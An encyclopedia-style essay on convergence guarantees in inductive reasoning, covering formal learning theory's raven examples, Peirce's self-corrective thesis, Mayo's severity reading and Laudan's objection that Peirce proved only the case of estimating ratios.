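# Convergence guarantees for self-correcting inductive methods

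## What it means for a method of reasoning to converge

A convergence guarantee is a proof that a method of reasoning will reach the right answer to a question, or come as close to it as desired, if the reasoner keeps applying the method to new observations. The proof shows that errors will not last, but not whether the current answer is right. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce based a defence of scientific reasoning on this idea in the late nineteenth century, and it is now common in statistics, machine learning and formal learning theory, a mathematical branch of epistemology. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, proposes the name "convergentism" for the whole tradition and judges it nearly lost in contemporary philosophy, though it is prominent in data science.

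The guarantees respond to a difficulty about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Even if every raven seen so far was black, it does not follow that the next one will be. Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, that the course of nature could change without contradiction, so no demonstration can rule out a white raven tomorrow. He also held that the past success of induction cannot justify it, because every argument from experience depends on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and the defence therefore goes "in a circle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that scholars still dispute how sceptical a conclusion he meant to draw, and that some read him as describing how the mind works, not as denying that induction has any justification.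 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds that Hume rarely used the word "induction" and that the textbook problem took shape only in the twentieth century, though neither this history nor the dispute over his intentions weakens the argument.

One response is to argue for a weaker link between evidence and conclusion, in which the evidence makes the conclusion probable, confirms it, or warrants it. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, contrasts this with formal learning theory, which keeps truth as the goal but gives up the demand for certainty, and does not dispute Hume's point about the next raven. It judges a whole policy for answering a question as evidence comes in, by whether the policy ends up at the truth in every situation the inquirer regards as possible.

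### The parts of an inductive problem

An ornithologist might examine ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. B stands for a black raven and W for a non-black one.

A **data sequence** is the endless series of observations that a possible world would supply. In one world the sequence is B, B, B and so on forever, while in another it starts B, B, W. A data sequence is usually written $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon|n$ is its first $n$ entries, which are all the ornithologist has after observing $n$ ravens. The inquiry doesn't actually have to go on forever. As Lin notes, the all-black sequence represents a world in which every raven the ornithologist met would be black if her inquiry went on indefinitely.

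Her **background assumptions** are the set of data sequences, $K$, that she treats as possible before looking. In Lin's version of the raven problem she assumes that either all ravens are black or a counterexample would turn up sooner or later. This excludes a world with a single white raven that hides from every observer, and the exclusion is doing real work. Hendricks and Symons (2011), in *Limiting Skepticism*, distinguish two ways in which evidence can fall short. Under global underdetermination, two worlds differ in the right answer and yet no evidence will ever favour one over the other, so inquiry is futile. Under local underdetermination, which they take over from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, every finite stretch of the data could have arisen whether the hypothesis is true or false, though the complete sequence may still settle the matter. The raven problem with Lin's assumption is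 of the local kind, and convergence guarantees can get a grip on it. Against the hidden white raven no method has any chance. (One can also shrink the question to whether all *observed* ravens are black, which has the same effect.)

An **inductive method** is a rule that takes any finite set of observations and returns a conjecture, an estimate or a probability. It is written as a function $\delta$, where $\delta(\varepsilon|n)$ is the output after $n$ observations. For the raven question, the possible outputs are "all black", "not all black" and a question mark for "no guess yet". Schulte stresses how little this definition assumes. It doesn't specify how the inquirer gets from data to answer, or whether she believes the answer, accepts it provisionally or merely posits it.

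### A bold method and a cautious one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes two methods the ornithologist could use. With the bold method, she conjectures "all black" once the first raven is black, keeps that answer as long as only black ravens appear, and switches permanently to "not all black" at the first exception. With the skeptical method, she never goes beyond what the evidence entails, so she outputs a question mark until a non-black raven appears and "not all black" from then on.

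The bold method converges to the correct answer in every world in $K$. If all ravens are black, its answer is correct from the first observation and never changes. If some raven is not black, the background assumption guarantees that the first exception appears at some finite position, say the fortieth. The method's answer is then wrong for the first thirty-nine observations, changes once, at the fortieth, and stays correct after that.

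An inquirer who follows the skeptical method never asserts a falsehood, but if all ravens are black, she never answers the question of whether they are, however long she looks. To reach the right answer in that case, she would have to go beyond the evidence at some point, which the skeptical method never allows. This objection concedes that the next raven might be white after any number of black ones, and it does not accuse the skeptic of irrationality or of overlooking the uniformity of nature. Someone who cares only about never asserting a falsehood may still prefer the skeptical method, so the objection has force only for those who want the question answered.

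After a thousand black ravens, the ornithologist using the bold method may have been right since the first, or the next bird may be the exception. Her data so far would be the same in either case, so she cannot tell which is true. In William James's phrase, "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the truth. Given her assumptions, she can be certain that the method will settle on the right answer, but she may never be certain that it has already done so.

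### Four strengths of success

A method can converge to the truth in several senses, and much of the dispute over self-correcting methods depends on which sense a given proof establishes. The table lists four, from strongest to weakest, each with a question about ravens for which no stronger kind of convergence is possible.

| Kind of success | What has to hold | A question that allows it |
|---|---|---|
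| Right by a fixed deadline | There is a sample size such that, in every world, the answer is right from then on | Are all ravens black, if any exception must appear among the first 500? |
| Right with certainty, at an unknown time | In every world there is a sample size at which the inquirer can stop and announce the right answer | Is the first non-black raven white or brown, if one is sure to turn up? |
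| Right in the limit | In every world there is a sample size from which the answer is right and stays right, with no announcement | Are all ravens black, if an exception may appear at any time? |
| Ever closer | In every world, and for every margin of error, there is a sample size from which the estimate stays within the margin | What share of ravens is black in the long run, if there is such a share? |

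Success by a fixed deadline is **uniform convergence**. **Convergence in the limit**, which Lin calls pointwise convergence, results from swapping two phrases in its definition. Write $H(\varepsilon)$ for the right answer on the data sequence $\varepsilon$, read $\exists n$ as "there is a sample size $n$" and read $\forall \varepsilon \in K$ as "for every data sequence in $K$". Then uniform convergence is

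$$\exists n \;\; \forall \varepsilon \in K \;\; \forall m \ge n: \;\; \delta(\varepsilon|m) = H(\varepsilon)$$

and convergence in the limit is

$$\forall \varepsilon \in K \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall m \ge n: \;\; \delta(\varepsilon|m) = H(\varepsilon).$$

The first formula requires one number that works for all worlds. Swapping the quantifiers, as in the second formula, lets each world have its own number, and there may be no upper bound on these numbers across worlds. The second formula therefore doesn't imply the first, just as everyone having a mother doesn't imply that one person is everyone's mother.

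Lin observes that no method achieves uniform convergence on the raven problem. Suppose that someone proposes a deadline $n$. Take one world where all ravens are black and another where the first exception is raven number $n+1$. The first $n$ observations are identical, so any method gives the same output in both worlds at the deadline. Since the right answers are opposite, the method is wrong or silent in at least one of them. Uniform convergence therefore requires stronger assumptions. If the ornithologist knows that any exception would appear among the first 500 birds, both the bold and the skeptical method have a deadline of 500, provided that the skeptic then draws the conclusion that her evidence and assumptions jointly entail.

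Certainty at an unknown time has the same order of phrases as convergence in the limit, but adds a signal that the inquirer has finished. In Hendricks and Symons's definition, she announces at some point that she is ready, then gives her answer, and only the first announcement counts. Suppose she knows that a non-black raven will turn up and wants to know whether the first will be white or brown. She can wait until she sees it and then answer. There is no deadline, because the bird may take arbitrarily long to appear, but when it does she knows she has finished. She can settle whether all ravens are black in this way only if the answer is no. "Not all ravens are black" is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, finite data eventually entail it. "All ravens are black" is only refutable, meaning that if it is false, finite data eventually contradict it. If it is true, she can never safely announce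 that she is ready. An inquirer who can settle a question with certainty can also settle it in the limit, by continuing to repeat her answer, but the converse is false. Learning theorists have worked out in general which questions allow which kind of success.

The fourth kind applies to numbers, and it rests on the mathematical notion of a limit. A series of numbers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ has the limit $L$ if, however small a margin one picks, the numbers from some point on all stay within that margin of $L$. In symbols, for every $t > 0$ there is an $N$ such that $|a_n - L| < t$ for all $n \ge N$. Say the ornithologist's first raven is white and every later one is black. The share of black ravens after $n$ observations is $(n-1)/n$, so it runs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and upwards. Its limit is 1. From the 101st raven on it is within 0.01 of 1, and from the 1,001st within 0.001, but it never equals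 1. If she gives the share so far as her estimate of the long-run share, then strictly speaking she is wrong every single time, and her estimates converge all the same. (The example also shows that a long-run share of 1 does not mean that all ravens are black.)

The order of phrases affects the strength of the guarantee here too. For every margin, there is a sample size that is large enough. If one sample size had to be enough for every margin, the estimate would have to be exactly right from that point on, and the fourth kind would be the same as the third. Degrees of belief can behave in the same way. Schulte mentions the question of whether a reasoner's degree of belief in the true generalisation will come arbitrarily close to 1, which it can do without ever reaching 1.

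Some series have no limit. For example, if ever longer runs of black ravens alternate with ever longer runs of white ones, the share of black ravens can rise and fall forever. A guarantee that an estimate will approach the long-run share must therefore assume that this share exists. Even then, someone who draws balls at random from an urn, putting each one back, can have an unlucky streak of any length, so we can't require the estimate to get ever closer to the true share in every possible world. Statisticians instead require a weaker property, which Lin calls by its usual name, statistical consistency. It means that for any margin of error and any probability below 1, there is a sample size from which the estimate falls within the margin with at least that probability.

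### Correcting a conclusion and replacing a method

"Self-correcting" can refer to correcting a conclusion or to correcting the method that produced it. When the ornithologist sees a white raven and gives up "all black", she corrects a conclusion but keeps her method, because the function $\delta$ already included the instruction to switch at the first exception. Every definition above concerns this first kind of correction. So does Peirce's standard in the passage that Lin quotes, where he justifies a conclusion by the method behind it, which, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error" of its own making. The condition "persisted in" means that the promise applies to someone who sticks with the method.

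A reviser is a reasoner who may replace her current inductive method with another. Scientists do this when they abandon one kind of statistical test for another, and a computer program could do it by rewriting its own learning rule. If the reviser's policy for switching is fixed in advance and depends only on the data, then the policy and the methods together form one larger inductive method, and the definitions apply to it. A guarantee for the larger method needs its own proof because it does not follow from guarantees for the parts.

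The ravens example shows how convergence can fail. Let method $k$ answer "not all black" for the first $k$ ravens, regardless of their color, and then follow the bold method. Each such method converges to the right answer because its opening phase ends. Now suppose a reviser uses method 1 on the first raven, method 2 after the second, method 3 after the third, and so on. She is always in the opening phase of her current method. If all ravens are black, she therefore answers "not all black" forever, although any of the methods would have led her to the truth had she kept using it. Rotating among only the first ten methods would have done no harm, because all ten agree with the bold method from the eleventh raven on. Rotating among infinitely many can fail because, although each method eventually settles, no single sample size is enough for all of them to have settled.

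## Peirce's argument that inquiry corrects its own errors

Peirce stated his argument most compactly in his Harvard lectures of 1903. Induction, he said, is the experimental testing of a theory. Its conclusion may be wrong at any given stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". The **self-corrective thesis** is the claim that scientific method is justified by this tendency to correct its own errors. Mayo (2005) defends a version of it in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, though she quotes Nicholas Rescher's verdict that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science has drawn more severe criticism.

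Peirce took twenty-five years to reach the 1903 formulation, and his earlier versions claim less. The dates need some care because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* warns, the editors of his *Collected Papers* often joined passages from different periods into a single entry. His work for the U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey from 1859 to 1891 helps to explain the thesis. According to the same article, he measured gravity with pendulums there and constantly had to deal with measurement errors.

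### From an urn to a cargo of wheat

The earliest version, in Peirce's *The Probability of Induction* (1878), concerns reliability more than correction. Many treatises held that someone who has seen the tide rise $m$ times should give a probability of $(m+1)/(m+2)$ to its rising again, which is 4/5 after three tides. Peirce objected that this figure depends on treating every proportion of rises as equally probable beforehand. One could just as well treat every *sequence* of rises and failures as equally probable. Then the two sequences of four that begin with three rises have the same probability, so the chance of a fourth rise is 1/2, and it remains 1/2 however many tides one has watched. Peirce argued that we would need many universes to sample from to say how probable a law of nature is.

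Instead of this question, he asked how often a given procedure leads to a conclusion near the truth, which he thought could be answered. If one ball in three in an urn is white and we draw four balls, putting each one back, then on average 32 out of 81 such samples contain one white ball and 24 contain two. The estimate is therefore usually 1/4 or 1/2, since no sample of four can give exactly 1/3. Larger samples give better estimates, at a rate that mathematicians had already worked out. An inquirer can know "the degree of trustworthiness of our proceeding", even though she can't attach a probability to her conclusion.

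Peirce introduced the idea of correction in "A Theory of Probable Inference" (1883). Suppose someone knows that nine tenths of the beans in a bag are good and predicts the same ratio for a handful. If the first handful has a different ratio, further handfuls will still match her prediction on average. Now suppose she knows only the ratio in the handful and infers the ratio in the bag. If she is wrong, further handfuls will not match her inference, and she will eventually have "modified" it "so as to become true". Peirce still used this contrast twenty years later, in the Lowell lecture preserved as *MS 473-474* (1903).

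Peirce thought this argument needed no premise about the uniformity of nature, which John Stuart Mill had made the basis of induction. In *§16. Reasoning from Samples*, he concludes from a run of throws that about half of all throws of a die are odd, and that odd and even follow one another irregularly. He asks how any principle of uniformity could account for the truth of that conclusion. He did admit that nothing must interfere with chance. A man who places imaginary bets around a gambling hall could get a false idea of how often red turns up if a devil looked at each card first and influenced him to bet or hold back. Peirce thought the "wonderful self-correcting nature" of inductive inference would expose even such interference, as long as it wasn't overwhelming. He gave no proof, and the arithmetic of sampling doesn't supply one, because it assumes the random draws that the devil prevents.

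In an 1892 essay against determinism, Peirce gives the example of a ship that arrives at Liverpool with a cargo of wheat. Machinery stirs the whole cargo thoroughly, and an inspector takes twenty-seven thimblefuls from different parts of the hold. Four fifths of the grains are of the better grade, so he infers that about four fifths of the cargo is too. Peirce called this inference provisional. The inspector claims only that he would get as close as he liked to the true ratio if he kept sampling and correcting, not that he is close yet.

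To put numbers on this, let $p$ be the true share of better grain and $n$ the number of grains in a random sample. The standard error, which measures how far the sample share typically falls from $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 100 grains, the standard error is 0.04. About 95 samples in 100 give a proportion within two standard errors (0.08) of the true one, so the inspector will usually find between 72% and 88%. With 10,000 grains, two standard errors are 0.008, and he will usually find between 79.2% and 80.8%. Sampling a hundred times as many grains makes the margin ten times narrower.

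The inspector doesn't know $p$, but $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, so with 10,000 grains two standard errors are at most 0.01 for any cargo. This is close to uniform convergence, except that the sample size is enough only with high probability.

Peirce allowed such margins of error only where the inspector knows that the grains are independent draws and has chosen in advance what to look for. If the inspector can't establish this, Peirce thought that induction keeps its "essential validity", but that the inspector can say only that the estimate will eventually be close, not by what margin. Peirce extended this claim, writing that even if the ratio fluctuated irregularly forever, we could find the approximate limits within which it fluctuates.

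I think a simple case shows that this is false in general. A supplier who knows the inspector's rule for estimating the upper limit can hold the running share at 80% until the estimate is near 80%, then raise the share to 90%, bring it back down, and wait again. If the estimate always returns to about 80% eventually, the share keeps reaching 90% and the inspector keeps being wrong. If the estimate stops returning to about 80%, the share stays at 80% and the inspector never settles on the correct limit.

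### Random sampling and choosing the question in advance

In 1883, Peirce set two conditions on a sound induction. The inquirer must draw the sample at random and must decide which character to test for before examining the sample. He called the second condition **predesignation**. He still included both conditions when he defined quantitative induction in the early drafts of *A Neglected Argument* (1908).

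If the inspector samples only the top of the hold, and 90% of the grain there is of the better kind, his estimates will converge on 90% even if that is wrong for the whole hold. Taking more grain from the top will narrow his margin of error but won't correct the estimate. He has to change how he samples, which is why Peirce told inquirers to restrain their own preferences and, if they found that hard, to use dice or a lottery wheel.

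To show what goes wrong without predesignation, Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, but nobody should expect the same of the next poet. An ingenious enough person can find some such pattern in any sample, so finding one is not evidence about the population.

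Peirce's real example was a proposal by the chemist Lyon Playfair, who had noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal are close to the square, cube and fourth roots of carbon's atomic weight, and suggested that other elements would follow the same pattern. Playfair adjusted the formula to fit silicon and again to fit boron, so Peirce counted neither as support. That left eight specific gravities for which Playfair had fixed the law beforehand, and it held for four. Peirce then paired each element's specific gravities with the atomic weight of a different element and found about as many agreements, so chance alone could account for Playfair's success.

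In the second part of her paper, Mayo gives a modern version. Researchers compare women who take hormone replacement therapy with women who don't, on 20 different factors, and report the one factor on which the treated women look best. Their test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on any single factor. If the treatment does nothing and the factors are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

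Peirce allowed exceptions to predesignation. He calculated that testing 1,000 characters on the same sample makes the probable error only about five times as large as testing one, so a sample 25 times as large makes the inference as secure as before. Because people notice only a limited number of striking characters, a very large sample can partly substitute for predesignation. A fresh sample also helps, because by then the inquirer has already named the pattern she is looking for.

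### Correcting the premises

In an 1898 lecture on the first rule of logic, Peirce extended the thesis to the data themselves. He said that induction "not only corrects its conclusions, it even corrects its premises", a line that Mayo thinks Peirce's critics have overlooked. His example came from astronomy, where the position that a catalogue gives for a fundamental star is far more accurate than any of the observations used to calculate it.

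Averaging explains how this can happen. If each observation is typically off by one unit and the errors are independent, the average of 100 observations is typically off by a tenth of a unit. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the observations share, but Peirce used another example to show how such an error can be corrected. Someone who builds a mortality table from the census will notice that far more men give their age as 21 than as 20, although people usually prefer round numbers. This is probably because men under 21 find it useful to be thought older. The statistician can then estimate how many of the reported 21-year-olds are really 20 and correct the figures.

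To make these corrections, the astronomer needs only more observations, while the statistician needs to know roughly what a normal age distribution looks like and why people lie about their age. If everyone had overstated their age by the same amount, she might not have been able to detect the error from the census alone. Peirce's examples show that inquirers can often correct their premises, but not that they always will.

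In the same lecture he said that "every sort of science" corrects itself, including mathematics, where adding a column of figures upwards as well as downwards serves the same purpose as enlarging a sample. He thought deduction corrected itself more slowly, since mathematicians overlooked an error in Euclid until they had developed non-Euclidean geometry. By 1903 he was using "induction" for any course of experimental investigation, so the thesis covered much more than the estimation of ratios. In *§3. Inductive Reasoning* he included sciences whose practitioners cannot vary the conditions at will.

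### Crude, qualitative and quantitative induction

Peirce came to distinguish three kinds of induction, and correction works differently in each.

In **crude induction**, someone accepts a universal claim because nobody has established an exception. Peirce's example in *MS 841* (1908) is the conclusion that there are no fairies. He called this the weakest kind of argument, since a single well-established exception refutes its conclusion. In 1883 he had denied it any validity, but in *MS 475-476* (1903) he allowed that it is "not entirely unjustifiable". The ornithologist's bold method is a crude induction, so the kind Peirce ranked lowest has a guarantee in the limit, given her background assumptions. It ranks lowest because she has no idea how likely she was to have met an exception by now.

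A similar defence appears in Peirce's 1903 Harvard lectures, in a passage reprinted in *§3. Pragmatism* (2004). He reports that many scientists think one may infer that something will never happen, provided it could not happen without being detected.

In **qualitative induction**, the inquirer derives predictions from a hypothesis and checks them. The test is stronger if the predictions differ in kind from the facts that suggested the hypothesis, and if they would be surprising if the hypothesis were false. Failed predictions expose the error but don't supply a better hypothesis. When Playfair's law failed for phosphorus, chemists learned that the law was not general, but not what should replace it. Peirce assigned the framing of explanatory hypotheses to abduction. In *MS 473-474*, he wrote that induction only appraises a theory that someone has already proposed.

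In quantitative induction, the inquirer estimates a ratio from a sample, and further sampling both exposes an error in the estimate and supplies the corrected value. If the first 100 grains suggest a share of 85% and the next 9,900 bring it down to 80%, the new estimate is 80%. The mathematics of sampling supports the self-corrective thesis here, but it does not apply to qualitative induction, where someone still has to think of the right theory. Laudan starts from this difference when he charges that Peirce proved only a trivial case.

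### Truth as what inquiry would settle on

Peirce also argued, in *The Probability of Induction*, that induction must succeed in the long run if reality is nothing more than what people would finally believe after enough investigation. Wiggins (2006), in *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method*, quotes Peirce's later description of an 1877 paper as beginning from the settlement of belief and tracing how the conception of truth develops from this under the action of experience.

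If truth is what inquiry would settle on, then convergence to the truth is partly a matter of definition. If sufficient investigation would end in a stable opinion, that opinion is true on this account, and nobody needs to check it against anything further. But the definition leaves open whether investigation of a given question would ever reach a stable opinion, and whether a particular method, such as consulting tea leaves, would lead to that opinion however long it was used.

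The definition also changes what some questions are about. In 1892 Peirce excluded from the true ratio any wheat that could never turn up in a sample or be heard of afterwards, so on his view the inspector's conclusion was never about that wheat. By the same reasoning, a white raven hidden from every observer would not make "all ravens are black" false, though most people would say it does. The exclusion removes a kind of failure that no method could avoid, but it also narrows the claim, and someone who cares about the hidden raven will not accept it. The margins of 0.08 and 0.008 are unaffected, because they come from random sampling and hold on any account of truth.

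Peirce's mature view was that we may hope inquiry will reach a stable opinion. He was scathing about philosophers who turned such hopes into premises. In 1892 he wrote that to "postulate" a proposition is no more than to hope that it is true, and he compared those who do so to a man who asks for a loan and, when asked for security, replies that he "postulated" the loan. He therefore made his own claim about the wheat conditional, saying that further experience will reveal the ratio's ultimate value "if it have any ultimate value".

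Someone who investigates a question has to hope that investigation could answer it, since otherwise there would be no point in starting. That hope gives her a reason to inquire, but no reason to think that her present conclusion is nearly right or that this particular question can be answered by investigation. Reichenbach later relied on a similar condition in his formal defence of the straight rule, which projects the observed frequency into the long run.

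### Mayo's reading: would the test have caught the error?

Mayo thinks that by "correction" Peirce meant that a good test would probably have exposed a specific error if it had been there. She thinks critics have misread him as meaning that estimates improve as the sample grows towards infinity. She states the idea as a condition of **severity**. A hypothesis $H$ passes a severe test with data $x$ if $x$ accords with $H$ and the test would very probably have produced a result that accorded less well with $H$ if $H$ were false.

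In one of her illustrations, ten well-calibrated scales all show that a person has gained no weight over some period. We should believe them because ten good scales would hardly ever all miss a gain large enough for them to register. More weighings would bring the average closer to the true weight, but that isn't why we should believe these ten. The "long run" consists of imagined repetitions of the same ten weighings, so the sample stays at ten.

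Her main example is a test of whether ten years of hormone replacement therapy raises the risk of cancer. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers randomly assign 20,000 women, half to the therapy and half to no therapy, and that 300 treated and 240 untreated women develop cancer. If the therapy makes no difference, the 540 cases would split between the groups roughly like 540 coin tosses, and the treated group would have at least 60 more cases than the untreated group in only about one in 200 trials, which gives a p-value of 0.005. The hypothesis that the therapy raises the risk therefore passes with a severity of about 0.995. If that hypothesis is nevertheless false, the researchers can find out by repeating the trial, because they will rarely get such a large excess again.

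Suppose instead that the counts were 280 and 260. An excess of 20 could easily be chance, but that doesn't show the therapy is harmless. Mayo would ask which increases in risk the trial would probably have revealed. An extra 70 cases per 10,000 women would have produced an excess larger than 20 about 98% of the time, so the researchers can infer with high severity that the increase is smaller than that. They don't have the same grounds for ruling out an extra 20 cases.

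This reading explains why Peirce insisted on random sampling and predesignation, which would be odd if he cared only about the infinite long run, and it fits his 1878 emphasis on the trustworthiness of a procedure. It also explains why crude induction is so weak, because failing to find an exception means little if nobody would have found one anyway. But I don't think it can be all he meant. In the 1892 passage on the wheat, Peirce writes that the approximation will become "indefinitely close in the long run", which is the reading Mayo sets aside.

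The severity reading concerns the data at hand, so an inquirer can use it now, but it weakens the 1903 "must correct the error" to "would probably have detected the error". To calculate that probability, she needs to trust her assumptions about how the data arose. Mayo replies that inquirers can test those assumptions too, as the statistician did with the census. For a hypothesis about a ratio or a risk, they can also say fairly exactly how it could be false. This is much harder for a broad scientific theory, because it could be false in ways that nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate how likely a test would have been to expose those.

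## Laudan's objection that only a trivial case was proved

Peirce claimed that every kind of scientific inquiry corrects its own errors, but the mathematics he relied on concerns ratios. The philosopher Larry Laudan based the best-known objection to the self-corrective thesis on this gap. *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (Laudan 1981, first published in 1973) traces a neglected tradition of nineteenth-century writing about method and then turns to recent inductive logic. Bakalis (2010) quotes the central passages in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, a dissertation defending Peirce. In them, Laudan says that Peirce set out to show that all the methods of science correct themselves, proved it only for quantitative induction, and then wrote as if he had covered the other kinds of induction too. Laudan adds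 that Peirce ignored deduction and abduction, which is a little unfair about deduction, since Peirce had discussed adding up a column of figures twice.

### Refuting, comparing and replacing

Laudan, as quoted by Bakalis, divides the self-corrective thesis into two claims. The first, **refutation**, is that scientific method will refute a false theory in the long run. The second, **replacement**, is that science also has a method for finding an alternative closer to the truth than the refuted theory. In a note to *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, Mayo (2005) explains that Laudan regarded the version with replacement as the strong thesis. A weaker thesis substitutes **comparison** for replacement, claiming only that if someone proposes an alternative, science can determine unambiguously whether it is closer to the truth than the refuted theory.

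Suppose one player picks a point on a map and another tries to find it. Telling the guesser only "wrong" after each guess corresponds to refutation, telling her "warmer" or "colder" to comparison, and telling her "go three kilometres north" to replacement. With refutation alone, she may make a million guesses without getting any nearer.

Even the claim that false theories will eventually be refuted needs a proof, because some false claims can't be refuted. If all ravens are black, "some raven is white" is false, but no finite number of black ravens contradicts it. Scientists also need assumptions about their instruments and the starting conditions to derive a prediction from a theory. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that when the prediction fails, they learn that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies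 that Quine has not shown that it would be reasonable to keep the theory by blaming something else every time. Laudan therefore doesn't doubt that scientists can refute theories in practice, but his appeal to what is reasonable doesn't prove that every false theory will eventually be refuted.

Proving that a method refutes false theories would not show that it replaces them with theories closer to the truth. Laudan accepts that, for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many mutually contradictory theories each entail that evidence. Discarding one theory therefore leaves indefinitely many others, some of which may be further from the truth. An astronomer who considers only circular orbits can correctly refute one circle after another and never arrive at the planet's elliptical orbit.

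Replacement doesn't guarantee convergence either. If the errors of successive theories were 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, halving the distance to 1 each time, every theory would be closer to the truth than the one before, but the error would always stay above 1. The theories converge on the truth only if the improvements add up to the first theory's entire error.

Comparing theories by their closeness to the truth requires a definition of "closer". One estimate of a ratio is closer than another if it differs less from the true value, but closeness is harder to define for theories. In 1963 Karl Popper proposed that theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B implies every truth that A implies and no falsehood that A doesn't, and B also either implies some further truth or avoids some falsehood that A implies. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, by this definition,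 no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

Suppose that both theories are false and that B implies a truth $t$ that A does not. Since B is false, it implies some falsehood $f$, so it also implies the falsehood "$t$ and $f$". A does not imply this conjunction, because A would then imply $t$, so B implies a falsehood that A does not. Now suppose instead that A implies a falsehood $g$ that B does not. A then also implies "if $f$ then $g$", which is true because $f$ is false. B does not imply this truth, because B implies $f$ and would then imply $g$ as well.

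Philosophers have since proposed other measures, so comparison may still be possible. But the result shows that anyone who claims science gets closer to the truth has to say what that means. Laudan made a similar complaint in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, where he found many statements of scientific realism too vague to evaluate.

### A model taken from arithmetic

Laudan claims that the self-corrective thesis began as an analogy with arithmetic. *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis* (Lugg, 1984), a review of the book that contains Laudan's chapter, describes how explanations in terms of unobservable things lost favour under Newton's influence and then revived with writers such as the English physician David Hartley and the Genevan physicist Georges-Louis Le Sage. Nobody can derive a theory about invisible particles directly from observations, so its defenders had to explain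 how starting from a guess could lead to knowledge.

In *Observations on Man* (1749), Hartley compared the use of hypotheses to two techniques of calculation. One was the rule of false position. To find a number that makes 15 when one adds a quarter of it, guess 4. Four plus its quarter is 5, which is a third of 15, so the answer must be three times the guess, or 12. The other was the approximation of roots. To find the square root of 2, start with any positive guess $x$ and replace it with

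$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{2}{x}\right).$$

Starting from 1, the rule gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.41422, while the square root of 2 is about 1.41421. The first step can overshoot if the guess is very low, but every later step brings the value closer to the root. Someone calculating a root never has to think of a new idea, because the rule supplies the next guess.

On Laudan's account, Peirce inherited the general claim from this tradition but could support it only where a similar rule exists. The wheat inspector's rule is to count more grains and replace his old ratio with the new one. Sampling is less reliable than calculating a root, since a few unrepresentative grains can make the estimate worse for a while, but the inspector always knows how to produce his next estimate.

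Lugg doubts parts of this history. Laudan attributes the general acceptance of the thesis to the return of hypotheses and the later loss of faith in infallible methods. Lugg points out that this faith declined only long after hypotheses had returned, so the return can hardly explain the decline. He also thinks Laudan relies too much on what scientists said about method and too little on how they worked. These doubts affect Laudan's account of how the thesis became popular, but not whether Peirce proved it.

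### Phlogiston and the extra weight

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. If phlogiston has weight, a metal should become lighter when strong heat turns it into a powdery calx. In fact, 100 grams of tin produce about 127 grams of calx. If a chemist's first figure for the calx is wrong, more weighings will correct it, just as more grains correct the inspector's ratio. But the chemist can't learn what to believe in place of the phlogiston theory by weighing the calx more often. The extra 27 grams could be explained by phlogiston having negative weight, by particles of fire passing through the walls of the vessel and lodging in the metal, or by the metal taking up part of the air.

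Antoine Lavoisier pursued the idea that the metal takes up air and eventually arrived at oxygen. Bakalis, who uses this episode to test Peirce's account of inquiry, counts four successive hypotheses before chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory. Even that theory was wrong in places. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. Most people would still say that his theory was closer to the truth than its predecessor, but they would be weighing one part of it against another. Nobody has to do that when comparing two estimates of a ratio.

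Peirce attributed the success of abduction, the framing of new hypotheses, to an affinity between the human mind and nature. He argued that scientists hit on nearly the right hypothesis after some dozens of guesses, although trillions were possible. Laudan dismisses the idea as "an inarticulate faith". Bakalis replies that Peirce supported it with a theory of perception, an evolutionary account of instinct and the history of science.

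The reply shows that Peirce had reasons, but those reasons can't establish a guarantee. The history of science is mainly a record of problems that people solved, so it contains many successful guesses, and we can't learn from it how many problems will never be solved by guessing. Peirce said in 1903 that the method *must* correct the error, and even a strong tendency to guess well would not show that.

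### What Peirce's defenders can save

Peirce's late writings support Laudan's charge that Peirce extended the result for ratios to theories without a new argument. In a 1908 draft of *A Neglected Argument*, he groups qualitative and quantitative induction together as "gradual" induction. He says that each new instance leads to a new estimate of "the proportion of truth in the Hypothesis", and that for any given degree of error, all estimates after some point will contain less.

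When a method estimates what share of the grains in a cargo have some property, self-correction means that its estimates converge to a limit. Applying this to a theory would require treating the theory's predictions as a population to sample from, but there is no defined population of predictions to sample at random. A chemist could raise the phlogiston theory's success rate by testing what it implies about which materials burn, and lower it by testing what it implies about the weight of calxes. Even if everyone agreed on how to choose predictions, testing them would only estimate the old theory's success rate and would not produce a new theory.

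Mayo replies that qualitative and quantitative induction differ only in degree. In quantitative induction the inquirer can measure a test's power to expose errors, while in qualitative induction she can only call the test strong or weak. Peirce admitted that "there is no measurable quantity" in the qualitative case.

Lavoisier's qualitative test with tin was strong, although he could not have attached an error probability to it. In 1774 he heated tin in sealed glass vessels. If fire particles had passed through the glass, the sealed vessels should have become heavier, but their weight stayed the same. When he opened them, air rushed in and their weight rose by about as much as the tin had gained. This result counted against fire particles as the source of the tin's added weight and in favour of something in the air.

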